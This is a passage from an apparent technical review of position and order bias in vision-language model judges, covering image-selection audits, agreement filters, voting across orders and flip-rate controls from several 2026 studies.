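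The larger model had more consistent preferences about aesthetics, but they were not noticeably closer to the designers'. One possible reason is that the newly consistent pairs were close calls for people as well. Under the same assumption as before, even a sixth designer would match the majority on only about 55% of the pairs that split 3–2. Another possible reason is that the model's preferences differ systematically from the designers'. Breaking down the results by the designers' vote would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model agreed with the designers only half the time on newly consistent pairs where they had voted 5–0, close calls could not be the reason.

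Some of the flips may come from random error rather than a slot preference. Awuni and colleagues point out that a judge that independently picks its preferred option with probability r in each order will flip on 2r(1 − r) of pairs, which is never more than 50%. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma are below that limit, so their flip rates alone do not establish position bias. The other four models are above it.

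*TASTE* says the models are limited by calibration rather than perception, because position bias lowers their accuracy. That may be true of Qwen3-VL-4B, which makes few consistent choices, though those are fairly good. It does not explain the 32B model, which has much less position bias but agrees with designers no more often.

Position bias can fall while agreement with humans rises if a model also learns something about what people prefer. The human-selected examples in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* produced both changes in Qwen3-VL-8B. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark that compares the outputs of computer-vision methods, trained the small model Gemma-4-E4B on pairs of responses that gave the same evidence but chose different letters, with pairs for every rotation of the options. The trained judge gained 10.6 points and favoured the last option less.

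## Selecting images for users: what agreement across orders shows

When a system generates several images for one request, a VLM can choose which one the user sees. If the VLM has position bias, the order of the files can decide whether the user gets a good or a bad image. *When the Judge Acts* (Huichan Seo, October 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the models in *TASTE*. It also tested filters that keep a choice only if the model repeats it when the images are reordered or another model agrees.

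### Requests, images and ratings

The images and ratings came from an existing dataset, *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), which contains 983 short requests for scenes from family life, religion, etiquette, greetings and holidays in ten countries. Four generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux 1.0-dev, GPT-Image and Imagen 3) each made one image per request. Three people from the country concerned rated each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the request, including details that the request only implied, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. The raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

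Seo used 300 of these requests, 30 per country. Four images were available for 200 requests and three for the other 100, usually because Imagen 3's safety filter had blocked the fourth. Qwen received the request and the labelled images, but not the ratings or the generators' names. It ranked the images and named the one to return. It judged each set in a default order and in two rotations of that order, for a total of 900 calls. The model always gave its most probable answer, so its choices changed because of the order, not random sampling.

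The audit scores a choice against the other images that were available for the same request. If h is the average human rating of the returned image, h* the highest rating in the set and h̄ the mean rating of the set, then

regret = h* − h, gain over random choice = h − h̄.

Regret is zero when the model returns a best-rated image. Gain is zero when it does as well as picking an image at random, and negative when it does worse.

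One request was for a Chilean family lunch with children finishing a homemade *pastel de choclo* (a corn pie). The three images had ratings of 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83, and Qwen returned whichever came first.

| Rating of the first image | Regret | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.83 | −0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |

The three gains add up to zero, so a model that always picks the first slot averages zero gain across a full rotation. In any single order, though, its gain depends on which images come first.

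### How often the first image won

In the default order, the images that Qwen returned had an average rating of 0.770. Choosing at random would give 0.730, and always returning the highest-rated image would give 0.929. Qwen's gain over random choice was 0.039 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.062), about a fifth of the maximum possible gain of 0.199. No judge could realistically reach that maximum, because the highest of several noisy ratings is partly due to luck.

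Over all three orders, Qwen chose the first slot in 48.8% of calls. Choosing at random would give 27.8%, since a third of the sets have three images and the rest have four. Reordering the images changed which one Qwen chose on 59.7% of requests. A model that chose at random in each order would change its choice on about 92% of requests, and a model that always took the first slot would change it on all of them. Qwen's choices must therefore have depended on the images as well as on the slots.

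Seo fixed the main measures, the filter rules and the comparison with a second VLM before the main run. The paper labels the later work exploratory: the analysis of slots, the results on requests that a filter rejected, the comparison with CLIP, the tests of other answer formats and the run with a larger model. These later findings are more likely to be due to chance, although some of the effects are large.

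### When the order of the images follows their source

The default order sorted the images by file identifier, which usually put the same generator first. Judging by the published counts, that generator was probably Stable Diffusion in almost every set. Qwen chose Stable Diffusion's images about 124 times in the default order, and it also chose the first slot about 124 times in all three orders together. By the same reasoning, Flux normally came second, GPT-Image third and Imagen 3 fourth.

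Stable Diffusion's image came first in the default order, so that order alone could not separate a preference for Stable Diffusion from a preference for the first slot. In that order, Qwen selected Stable Diffusion's image for 41.3% of requests and GPT-Image's for 41.0%, so it appeared to favor the two generators equally. Over all three orders, the shares were 17.6% and 57.9%. People had rated GPT-Image's images highest, so Qwen's selections were closer to human ratings than the default order suggested.

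The rotations separate the effect of slot from the effect of source. The table shows how often Qwen chose each generator's images in each slot.

| Generator | Mean human rating | Slot A | Slot B | Slot C | Slot D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 0.854 | 86.7% | 61.4% | 41.0% | 27.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 0.785 | 65.8% | 15.4% | 16.6% | 19.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.660 | 41.6% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 3.5% |
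| Flux 1.0-dev | 0.639 | 22.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Every generator did best in slot A, and GPT-Image did best in every slot. Its images won more often from slot D than Flux images did from slot A. The first slot therefore seems to give an image an advantage, but the choice still depends on the images themselves. The comparison is not perfectly balanced, because three rotations cannot put each of four images in all four slots. GPT-Image appeared in slot D only 62 times.

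The default order probably lowered the measured gain too, because it put a generator with below-average ratings in the slot Qwen chose most often. A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, weights each generator's mean rating by how often Qwen chose it. This gives a gain of about 0.03 in the default order and 0.06 over the three orders. If GPT-Image had come first in the files, Qwen would have looked much better.

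File order may also explain an apparent social bias. Human raters found stereotypes at a slightly higher rate in the images Qwen returned in the default order than random choice would have produced (0.148 against 0.125). The difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing three kinds of error. About four fifths of it came from requests for which Qwen had returned a Stable Diffusion image. When the image was chosen by a vote over the three orders, the difference shrank to 0.007. An evaluator who had used only the default order might have attributed the difference to a preference in the model, when it came largely from the order of the files.

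Text judges can mislead in the same way. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, a Gemma judge alone disagreed with a balanced panel's verdict in 58.3% of comparisons. They estimate that about 88% of Gemma's choices in a single order followed the first position, though the disagreement could be mistaken for a strong preference for certain model families.

### Other labels and answer formats

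The preference for slot A could have come from the letter itself, which always went with the first image in the main run, or from the required ranking, which might have led the model to begin with the first label. Seo tested both possibilities in exploratory runs on the same 300 requests and added a fourth rotation for the sets with four images.

| Version | First slot chosen | Expected at random | Choice changed | Gain in the default order |
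|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 48.8% | 27.8% | 59.7% | 0.039 |
| One choice, no ranking | 44.8% | 27.8% | 54.0% | 0.047 |
| Two-character codes instead of letters | 51.8% | 27.8% | 62.7% | 0.021 |
| Four orders, four-image sets only | 52.5% | 25.0% | 72.5% | 0.028 |

The first image was chosen slightly more often with the codes than with letters, so this is position bias in the strict sense. Dropping the ranking reduced the preference only slightly, if at all.

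The four-order run gives the cleanest measurement of slot bias because every image appeared once in each slot. Slot A received 52.5% of the choices, B 20.4%, C 14.4% and D 12.8%. A fourth order adds another opportunity for the choice to change, and the run left out the three-image sets, so the higher rate of changed choices does not mean that the model had become less stable.

### Keeping only unanimous choices

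A system that can decline to choose might act only when the model picks the same image in all three orders. A model that chooses by slot alone can never pass this filter, because each rotation puts a different image in the slot it picks. A model that chooses at random would pass on about 8% of requests, compared with half for a single swap of two images.

Qwen chose the same image in every order for 121 of the 300 requests (40.3%). On these requests, its gain was 0.141, about two thirds of the maximum possible, and it chose a best-rated image 71% of the time. On the other 179 requests, the gain of its default-order choice was −0.030.

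The 0.141 describes a selected subset of requests, like the conditional agreement in *TASTE*. Seo argues that these unanimous requests were not easier, because the ratings within a set differed more (an average gap of 0.454 between best and worst, against 0.404), which left more room for error. But a wider gap also makes the best image easier to recognise.

The human ratings provide weak evidence for this selection. Qwen changed its choice on 62.8% of requests in the group with the narrowest spread of ratings and 53.6% in the group with the widest, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Images with widely different human ratings may still be hard for the model to choose between.

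The gain on the rejected requests was negative partly because the images were not in random order. When Qwen fell back on slot A, it usually returned a Stable Diffusion image, and these scored 0.07 below the overall average. In a random order, the first image is as good as any other on average, so position bias alone should bring the gain to about zero. The filter was therefore partly removing the effect of the default order, and the rejected choices would probably have looked less bad if the files had been shuffled.

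Adding the fourth order did not improve the filter. On the 200 four-image sets, requiring agreement across three orders kept 36.5% of requests with a gain of 0.139, while requiring it across all four kept 27.5% with a gain of 0.127.

The same idea can apply to parts of a judgement. *CriterAlign* (2026), a system that compares two pieces of code on several criteria, drops each criterion on which the verdict depends on the order and keeps the rest. Before filtering, the response in position A won 44.4% of the verdicts on single criteria and the response in position B won 31.5%. After filtering, the overall verdicts leaned towards B by 0.9 points, while the human reference answers leaned towards A by 1.6. Dropping single criteria is better than discarding whole comparisons, but the balanced totals are a modest achievement, because the filter keeps only verdicts that follow the content when the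 order is swapped and so removes a lean towards A almost by construction.

### Agreement between two biased models

Another common filter is to act only when two different models choose the same image. Seo paired Qwen with SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller open model that was a poor judge. It chose slot A or B 93.3% of the time, and reordering the images changed its choice on almost every request.

The table compares this filter with the others. "Gain on the rest" is the gain of Qwen's default-order choice on the requests the filter rejected.

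| Filter | Requests kept | Gain on these | Gain on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image in all three orders | 40.3% | 0.141 | −0.030 |
| Same image in at least two orders | 80.7% | 0.094 | – |
| Same image as SmolVLM2 | 19.7% | −0.060 | 0.064 |
| Same image as CLIP | 49.0% | 0.099 | −0.018 |

When the two VLMs agreed, their choice was worse than a random one, and when they disagreed, Qwen did better than its average. Seo attributes this to their shared preference for early slots, and the details support that explanation. The two models agreed on fewer requests than two random choosers would (19.7% against 27.8%), so they shared little besides a preference for slot A. In the default order Qwen rarely chose Flux, the usual second image, so most of their agreements were probably on the first. The gain of −0.060 is close to the 0.07 by which Stable Diffusion's ratings fell below the average.

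SmolVLM2's own gain, −0.073, has the same origin. The two slots SmolVLM2 chose most often were the first two, which usually held images from Stable Diffusion and Flux, and these had the lowest ratings. A model that ignored the pictures and always chose one of the first two would have had a gain of about −0.08, so SmolVLM2's result can be explained without supposing that it preferred bad images.

Whether the filter seemed to help or hurt therefore depended on the order of the images in the files. If GPT-Image had come first, agreement between the two models would probably have kept good images, and the filter would have seemed to work, even though the agreement would still have come from a shared preference for the first slot. The audit compared the models' choices when both saw the images in the same order. Showing them the images in different orders is a simple precaution, because a shared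 preference for the first slot then leads them to different images.

Agreement with CLIP worked much better. CLIP scores each image separately against the text of the request, so an image's position cannot affect its score. CLIP alone had a gain of 0.069, higher than Qwen's in the default order. A useful partner model can be small, but its errors must differ from those of the model it is paired with.

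Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared errors cost when text models vote. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges with ρ = 0.206, that is about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were more accurate, but their remaining errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them worth 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies did not make their mistakes independent.

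Agreement can also be uninformative when the correlation between judges' votes is low. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on pairs where judges with strong position bias already supported the other response, which made the majority wrong on nearly all of these pairs. As they reversed more answers, up to 20% of the total, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent while its verdicts became less reliable. The case was artificial and does not show how often such failures happen, but it is consistent with the example of Qwen and SmolVLM2, which rarely agreed and were mostly wrong when they did.

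### Voting over the orders

A system that has to return an image for every request can show the model the candidate images in several orders and return the one it picks most often. With three orders, this raised Qwen's gain from 0.039 to 0.065, close to CLIP's 0.069. It took about three times as long, a median of 10.6 seconds per request instead of 3.5.

Some of the improvement may not come from the vote, because the comparison is with the default order, which was a poor one for this model. By the rough estimate above, choosing one of the three orders at random would already have improved the result by about 0.06. A fairer test would compare the vote with the average of the three single orders.

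The vote's method of breaking ties also hurt its results. On 58 requests, Qwen chose a different image in each order, and the rule then returned whichever of those images came first in the default order. The published averages imply a loss of about 0.06 on these requests. If the tied images were of average quality, breaking the ties at random would have raised the overall gain to roughly 0.075.

Voting is useful when the order changes between votes, because asking again in the same order mostly repeats the same error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, five sampled votes from the text judge Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

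In the February 2026 study of text judges from the first section, balancing a printed list of scores mainly helped strongly biased judges. The study also found that ten readings in one fixed order gave only 8% of the improvement that came from averaging over ten different orders, while averaging over three different orders gave 70% and five gave 87%.

The order of the list can change which text is selected even when it hardly affects average agreement. In the same study, the top-ranked text changed on 15% to 41% of requests when the judges used balanced orders instead of a fixed one. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had the weakest overall bias, the winner still changed on 21% to 38% of requests. A user who receives only the winner would notice this, though it might not show up in a correlation over all the scores.

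### A larger model and the same filter

Seo also ran the larger Qwen3-VL-8B on the same requests, again as an exploratory test, with weights stored at lower precision to fit the model into memory. The 4B model gave the same answer with and without this compression in 94.9% of calls, so the compression does not explain the differences. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, assumes that the system returns a random image whenever the three orders disagree.

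| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First slot chosen | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Choice changed by reordering | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Gain on all requests | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Unanimous requests | 40.3% | 57.0% |
| Gain on unanimous requests | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| Gain on the rest | −0.030 | 0.068 |
| Overall gain with the filter and a random fallback | 0.057 | 0.067 |

The 8B model chose the first slot about as often as random choice would, and its gain was higher than CLIP's. The unanimity filter, which had helped the 4B model, made the 8B model worse. On the requests the filter rejected, the model's choices were still clearly better than random (95% interval 0.036 to 0.099), so replacing them with random images would lower the overall gain from 0.097 to 0.067. According to the paper, the filter mostly discards good decisions, but the average gain does not show how many of the individual decisions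 were good.

Both models did well on the unanimous requests, so looking only at those would have hidden this difference. The models differed in the quality of the choices that the filter rejected. An evaluator therefore needs human ratings for the rejected items too, and has to check those items again whenever the model changes.

The 8B model still changed its choice on 43% of requests, although it had no general preference for the first slot. It may have favoured different slots on different requests, or the best images may have been so close that small effects of order mattered. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of text judges, found a similar pattern. Its judges leaned only slightly towards the first response (+0.14 on a scale where zero means no preference), yet they kept their verdict in 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses were swapped.

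The 8B model showed position bias on HPDv3 and the designers' pairs, but not in Seo's test, which offered more images, asked for a ranking, and may have used images that were easier to tell apart. Any of these differences could explain why the bias disappeared.

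## Order effects in 2026 models, and how to tell them from random variation

A model that changes its answer after the options are reordered might also have changed it if asked the identical question twice. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 a model should always give its most probable answer, but differences in hardware or in how a provider processes requests can still change the answer. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of VLMs that do worse than smaller ones, reordered the answer options in several sets of image questions and also reran the original order on different machines. The reordering changed the results by about as much as the rerun did.

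### Repeating the question as a control

An evaluator can tell order effects from random variation by comparing how often a judge changes its choice when the order is swapped with how often it does when the same prompt is repeated unchanged. The table shows how often four hypothetical judges of image pairs would change their choice.

| Judge | After a repeat | After a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the image it prefers 95% of the time | 9.5% | 9.5% |
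| Picks slot 1 95% of the time, whatever it contains | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Never varies, but follows the slot on 60% of pairs | 0% | 60% |

If a judge chooses by content with some random error, its swap rate and repeat rate are equal. If it chooses only by slot, the two rates add up to 100%. A swap rate clearly above the repeat rate is therefore evidence that order matters.

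*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (October 2026) made this comparison with 616 pairs of edited photographs. Each judge saw two edits of the same photograph, made for the same request, and named the better one or called a tie. Of the five main judges, qwen3.5 had the largest gap between the two rates. As noted earlier, it reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after an identical repeat. The other four also changed more verdicts after a swap than after a repeat, and none exceeded 10.5% on repeats.

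A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed 45.5% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and 1.2% when the same order was repeated. The swap rate alone could not have distinguished an order effect from random error, which can produce any flip rate up to 50%, as Awuni and colleagues showed. But random error large enough to reverse 45.5% of verdicts after a swap would also have reversed far more than 1.2% on repeats.

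The study also compared the five main judges with human preferences, leaving out ties.

| Judge | Verdict kept after a swap | Agreement in one order | Agreement when both orders gave the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 89.9% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| gpt-5.5 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 79.6% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore (run on GPT-4o) | 68.8% | 72.6% | 82.7% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 35.2% | 49.9% | 36.7% |

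(The 35.2% for qwen3.5 leaves 64.8% of verdicts changed, slightly more than the 60.9% reversed, presumably because some verdicts changed to or from a tie.)

Conditional agreement is higher than single-order agreement for four judges, but for qwen3.5 it is only 36.7%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Qwen3.5 named the same winner in both orders on 31% of pairs. If that rate holds for the 438 pairs with a clear human preference, the 36.7% is based on about 136 pairs and is unlikely to be due to chance. A slot preference cannot explain it either, because that would leave agreement near 50%. Perhaps qwen3.5 preferred edits that people disliked, or sometimes named the wrong label.

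Newer judges have lower swap rates, but these were measured without a control. In *CodeHOI* (Park, Chang and Park, November 2026), four models each judged 120 pairs of animations of hands moving objects, in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 reversed its preference on 20.0% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 16.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol on 15.8% and GPT-6 Astra on 11.7%. A reversed pair counted as a tie, worth half a win to each side.

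Park and colleagues do not report repeat runs of identical prompts. A judge with no slot preference would produce the same rates if it picked its preferred animation 89% to 94% of the time, so the reversals could be entirely random. Opus and Astra also differ by only ten pairs.

### Six orders instead of two

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, June 2026) reports the largest of these audits, FACET-PROBE. It covers 12 datasets and 18 models, six commercial and 12 that anyone can download, with more than 400,000 trials. The researchers queried the models in May 2026. Each model answered each item six times, in up to six different orders. Depending on the dataset, the researchers reordered the answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, pictures, or a mixed sequence of text and pictures. When they reordered the options, the letters stayed in place, so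 that test measures selection bias.

An item counts as flipped if the six answers are not all the same:

flip rate = items with more than one distinct answer / all items.

This any-change rate rises with the number of orders, because each added order is another chance for the answer to change. Suppose order has no effect, and a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time and one particular alternative otherwise. Its answer would still change at least once on 9.5% of items with two queries, 14.3% with three and 26.5% with six.

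A fair control therefore needs six queries as well. Paruchuri and colleagues asked each question six times in its original order and subtracted the resulting flip rate:

excess = flip rate over six orders − flip rate over six repeats.

They ran this control at temperature 0 on two Gemini models and reported eight combinations of model and dataset they had verified. Four of these use either MedFrameQA, a set of medical questions with several pictures each, or MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions, which were given here with retrieved passages.

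| What changed order | Model | Six repeats | Six orders | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (MedFrameQA) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| Pictures (MedFrameQA) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Passages (MedXpertQA) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| Passages (MedXpertQA) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

For the order of answer options on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the excess over random variation made up about 51–75% of the flip rate. For the order of pictures, it made up 70% of the flip rate for Gemini-Pro and 29% for Gemini-Flash. Flash's excess of four percentage points is about eight of the 195 questions, so the evidence that picture order affected this model is weak.

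The subtraction gives only an estimate, as the paper acknowledges, because random variation and order can both affect the same item. If random variation alone would flip 10% of items and order alone 20%, and the two are independent, 28% will flip. Subtracting the 10% leaves 18%, slightly less than the true order effect of 20%. The method can also overstate the effect of order. If a model has seen the published question in training, its answers may vary less in the original order than in a new one, and the control will then understate the random variation.

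Higher temperatures make the subtraction less useful. For answer options, Gemini-Pro's excess fell from 5.2 points at temperature 0 to an average of 1.7 points at higher temperatures, probably because random variation had already flipped many of the items that order would have flipped.

The other 16 models have no matching control at temperature 0. This matters most for the Claude and ChatGPT models, whose reasoning interfaces did not accept a temperature setting. In a separate check, the six commercial models answered questions three times in the same order, and the answers differed in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 31% for ChatGPT 5.4-mini. Taking the majority of the three answers changed the flip rates by at most 4 points, so Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that random variation did not dominate their data. This is reassuring for questions on which one answer is clearly the most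 likely, but when two answers are almost equally likely, a majority of three is nearly as random as a single answer.

### Leading and small models

These are the any-change flip rates for some of the 18 models, without any subtraction.

| Model | Answer options reordered | Pictures reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 13% |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23% | 31% |
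| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27% | 26% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 45% | 18% |
| MedGemma 4B | 57% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 67% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79% | 35% |
| Mean of all 18 | 36% | 24% |

More capable models flipped less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between capability and average flip rate. The correlation may be somewhat inflated because both measures come from the same answers. Gemini-Pro had the lowest average flip rate over the five kinds of reordering, at 13.4%.

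Small models look much steadier when the pictures move than when the options move. MedGemma 4B, for example, flipped on 19% of items when the pictures moved and 57% when the options moved. A preference for certain letters may explain the difference. A model that always answers "A" never flips when only the pictures move, even if it ignores them, but it would flip on all or nearly all items when the options move. A low flip rate for picture order is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model also rarely flips when the options move.

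The options column is also weak evidence about questions with pictures, because it averages two sets of text questions, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. The audit tested answer order with pictures separately, using math problems from MathVision. Gemini-Pro flipped on 29% of a sample of these and Gemini-Flash on 35%. Harder questions may explain part of the increase, but the 11% in the table clearly does not apply to every visual test.

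### Questions that mention a picture's place

Reordering pictures is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. If the question is "What animal is in the second picture?", even a perfect model has to change its answer when the order changes. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore removed every item whose question or options mentioned a picture's position. This excluded 52 of the 70 items from Mantis-Eval, a general set of questions about several pictures, but only 5 of the 200 from MedFrameQA. Without this screening, a perfect model could have had a flip rate of up to 74% on Mantis-Eval.

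The screening looks for explicit mentions, so a question about pictures that show successive stages of a process could still pass, even though their order matters. The screening also left only 18 Mantis-Eval items. The published picture rates appear to give the two datasets equal weight. If so, a single Mantis-Eval item moves a model's rate by 2.8 points, as much as 11 MedFrameQA items, and small differences in that column mean little.

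Comparisons of two images don't have this problem, because the evaluator records which image the model chose and not its position.

### Changed answers without a favourite slot

A flip shows that an answer was unstable, but not that the model prefers a particular slot. The direction of the flips is better evidence of a preference. A judge that makes only random errors will pick the first slot in both orders about as often as the second slot in both orders. The text judges in *PRIMEAPE* picked the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%, a difference of about 11 points that indicates a preference for the first slot. These two cases make up 19% of comparisons, but the judges changed their verdict in 35%, so the remaining changes presumably involved a tie in one of the orders.

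*LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares text judges with people on advertising in chatbot answers, reports the share of verdicts that change when the two versions swap positions, and separately estimates each judge's preference for one position. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose estimated preference was compatible with zero in both test conditions, yet in one of them 13.1% of its overall verdicts changed after a swap.

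*Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) tested "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. In a text quiz with four options, one of these models, GPT-6 Luna, picked the first option in 97% of queries. A preference this strong could not have been inferred from its flip rate alone. When classifying photographs and satellite images with 20 to 100 possible labels, GPT-6 Luna gave the same label in all three shuffled orders on 51% of images, compared with 66–80% for the other decision models. Accuracy changed little between orders, typically by less than half a percentage point for the open models.

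When a question includes several pictures, reordering them may also change a model's answer because the model processes pictures in some positions less accurately. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, asked models to answer the same question separately for each picture in a series. With ten pictures, OpenFlamingo answered correctly about 52% of the time for the first picture and 60% for the last. GPT-4o was least accurate for pictures in the middle. Most VLMs use information from earlier pictures when processing later ones, but not the reverse. When Tian and colleagues removed this asymmetry, accuracy varied less between positions. Moving the important picture can therefore change a model's answer even if the model isn't biased towards a particular answer.

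The statistical model in FACET-PROBE does not separate these causes. It estimates the probability p that an answer matches the VLM's most common answer to that question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α(θ − β − δ − γ).

θ describes the VLM, while α and β describe the question. δ is the average effect of an order across a dataset, and γ is the additional effect of that order on one question. An "order" in this model is only a shuffle's number in a list of six, and shuffle three may put different content first on different questions. The paper calls δ systematic bias, but δ does not measure a preference for the first slot. All 18 VLMs share the same γ for a given question and order, so the spread of γ shows how strongly some orders affected the models in general. The estimated spread was 1.73 times as large for picture order as for option order, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

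### Why these flip rates are not comparable

GPT-4V changed its choice on 18% of quality comparisons in 2024, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed its preference on 20% of the animations in *CodeHOI*. These similar rates don't rule out progress, because the pairs were different. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that, even when the same comparison is repeated exactly, a text judge changes its verdict most often when the two answers are nearly equal. Two animations by leading models may be much harder to rank than a sharp photograph and a blurred one.

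The number of orders tested also affects the flip rate. Suppose a model gives at most two different answers to an item over six orders. Two randomly chosen orders will disagree a third of the time if the answers split five to one, and 60% of the time if they split three to three. Gemini-Pro's 10% flip rate for pictures would then correspond to a two-order rate of about 3% to 6%. The tasks differ too, but even without that difference, comparing Gemini-Pro's 10% directly with Astra's 11.7% would make Astra look steadier relative to Gemini-Pro than it is.

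The consistency expected by chance also depends on how often a judge calls a tie, as *mimeo* (2026) points out for text judges that were allowed to do so. A judge that answered at random, with 80% ties and 10% for each side, would give matching verdicts in both orders 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a random judge that could not call a tie.

### Prompts meant to reduce order effects

Paruchuri and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt, mainly on the two Gemini models. The most successful change was to have the model rewrite the material in a standard form and then answer from that version.

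| Questions | Model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (passages reordered) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 30% | 18% |
| MedXpertQA (passages reordered) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 26% | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro (options reordered) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10% | 9% |
| CommonsenseQA (options reordered) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 6% | 7% |
| MathVision (options reordered) | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 29% | 29% |
| MathVision (options reordered) | Gemini-Flash 3 | 35% | 35% |

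The rewriting helped one model on one set of text questions and did not help with the visual ones. The improvement is uncertain because each test used only 50 or 100 items. Gemini-Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA without the rewriting was 30% in this test but 20% in the comparison with identical repeats, a difference almost as large as the improvement. The flip rate rose again, to 29% for Gemini-Pro and 40% for Gemini-Flash, when a further step reconciled several passes.

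A short instruction about order raised the flip rate by 2 points on average across five models. Another prompt, which combined the standard form with step-by-step reasoning, slightly increased flips and lowered accuracy on both Gemini models. Allowing more reasoning before the answer worked better on hard questions. Gemini-Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA fell from 41% to 28% as the reasoning limit rose from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but it stayed near 11% on the easier MMLU-Pro.

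Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem either. In a version of MedXpertQA that revealed the evidence step by step, all seven models tested changed their answers more often than their stated confidence implied. The gap was 9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

The audit also tested methods that keep the prompt wording unchanged and present the options in several orders. When the system answered only if two orders agreed, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 64.8% on the 80% of items it answered. On text questions, this check detected between 47% and 80% of the items whose answers changed across six orders. A majority vote over three orders also reached 64.8%, without leaving items unanswered, and a vote over six reached 64.0%. These gains are smaller than the 5.7 points that cyclic permutation had added for older text models on science questions. There was also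 little room for improvement, since choosing the most accurate order with hindsight would have given only 67.4%.
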